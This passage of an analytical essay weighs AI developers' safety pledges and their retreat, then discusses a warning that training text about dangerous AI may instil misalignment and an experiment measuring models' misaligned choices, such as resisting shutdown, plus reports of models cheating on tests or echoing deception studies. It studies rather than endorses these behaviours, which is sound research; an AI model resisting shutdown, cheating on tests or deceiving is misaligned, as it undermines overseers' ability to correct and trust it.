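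Such a company could also promise to slow down if its rivals do. AI Lab Watch recommends that developers make such conditional commitments and explain what assurance they would need. Anthropic made a similar offer in June 2026, which Tech Trenches dismissed as a pledge the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, a mathematician said he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine. The offer requires little of Anthropic if nobody accepts it, but the company has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside it, which could help rivals check a slowdown. However, thezvi says the evaluators have not received all the access Anthropic promised.

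The explanations make different predictions, and some of them are testable.

| Evidence | If the record exposes priorities | If beliefs changed | If competition leaves no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from 2023 about the pause | Little planning for one | Plans for carrying one out, even alone | Plans that depended on rivals or governments |
| When the policy loosened | As a pause became expensive | After new findings about risks or remedies | As rivals caught up or refused to follow |
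| Private lobbying | Against binding rules | In line with the company's current view of the risk | For rules that bind everyone |
| Conduct with a secure lead | No slower | Depends on the findings | Slower |

The last row may explain part of Anthropic's recent conduct. The commenter who supplied the 80% and 60% figures thinks Chinese developers had started to fall behind by autumn 2026, so Anthropic had time to delay. But outside researchers had just estimated, according to WPXI, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A six-week delay in one training run is compatible with moving much faster overall.

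More than one explanation can be true of the same company. The employees who signed the letter may sincerely want to slow down even as the company's procedures keep turning their views into decisions to continue, as happened with the three managers at Orrin.

### Promises across the industry

Other developers' records help show whether Anthropic's change was unique. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment.

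OpenAI wrote this clause before it had reason to use it, so the clause is good evidence of what the company intended in 2025. If OpenAI later relaxes a safeguard because of a rival, that would not show that it had secretly changed its mind. Such clauses can also spread the effects of competition, because if several developers adopt one, a single careless release could permit them all to relax their safeguards at once.

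Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified levels of danger.

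When four companies with different leaders and histories move in the same direction, a shared cause is more likely than four separate failures of character. That cause could be competition, or all four could have found the promises useful for their reputations while those promises were easy to keep. The grades are limited because the institute chose reviewers who share its concern about advanced AI, and because four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, replied that the index penalises open developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

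In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. In an earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

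The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months earlier, in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the companies hardly develop models of their own. A high score also does not show that a promise changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. The study is therefore better evidence about how the promises were designed than about which companies meant them, since nobody had arranged to check whether companies kept them.

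More specific criticism can have clearer results: OpenAI widened its monitoring of its own AI systems in 2026 after an outside review found gaps.

### A published warning about training data

Safety policies cover dangers that developers identify themselves, but researchers also publish unsolicited warnings. One from March 2025 shows how little an observer can learn from the lack of a response. Alex Turner, under the pen name TurnTrout (2025), argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that writing about dangerous AI might help to create it. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and essays predicting that AI will deceive people. A model that learns to expect such behaviour from an AI might then behave that way itself.

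Turner proposed that researchers first build a way to measure the effect, then compare remedies on a small scale, and that a large developer try the remedies only if the earlier results were positive. He did not ask developers to filter their training data immediately. A developer that read Turner's warning and left all the text it described in its training data during 2025 was therefore following the order he proposed, so the delay does not show that the developer did not care.

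The small-scale test came in early 2026, when Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% extra artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one version and well for the other. The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. The artificial documents covered only some of these scenarios.

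| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The difference remained after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

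The researchers did not expect to recommend filtering. A model that knows little about how AI can go wrong would be worse at helping people prevent it and at advising governments about the risks. So a developer that took the warning seriously and followed the best evidence might leave every alarming essay in its training data.

The same inaction could have at least four explanations. One is that the developer may not have known of the warning. That is plausible for a small company but not for Anthropic, which had published a study showing that models trained on documents about cheating on their tests became more likely to cheat. Anthropic had also seen such writing affect an early version of Claude 4. According to its report, which a reader quoted in a reply to TurnTrout, the model sometimes referred to a fictional chicken company from an experiment that Anthropic had published about deceptive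 AI.

A developer may have known of the warning and doubted it. One reader of Turner's post pointed out that a model can learn about self-preservation from ordinary stories. In a study Turner cited, one of the texts that most influenced a model's preference to keep running was about a dying man facing a snake. Another reader expected the effect to matter for early systems but not for much more capable ones, which would work out the advantages of deception on their own. The 2026 experiment also leaves some room for doubt. Adding stories of bad AI raised misaligned choices only slightly, and not at all in scenarios the stories did not cover. After the later training, the model trained on those stories did better than the ordinary one. The experiment also tested choices between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

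A third possibility is that the developer was using another remedy. Anthropic has said that it plans systematic measures to make Claude follow its constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Such measures might address the same problem without removing any training text. Anthropic had also experimented with training a model on documents that describe it as a system that does not cheat, which is close to the remedy that worked best in 2026. Neither the plan nor the experiment shows what Anthropic leaves out of its training data.

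Finally, the developer may have been indifferent. Suppose that 95% of careful developers and 99% of indifferent ones would leave the text in. An observer who was 50% confident that a developer was indifferent should then be only 51% confident after learning that it left the text in.

A developer that did nothing would be harder to excuse, especially after Tice and colleagues' experiment. They found that adding good examples in only the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and that the method lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. A developer could test the method on a small model without changing its products, so its contracts and customers would not prevent a test. If 30% of careful developers and 80% of indifferent ones would neither test a remedy nor use one within a year, complete inaction should raise the estimated probability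 that a developer is indifferent from 50% to 73%. But outsiders usually cannot see such tests, and a developer has little reason to announce what it puts into its training data.
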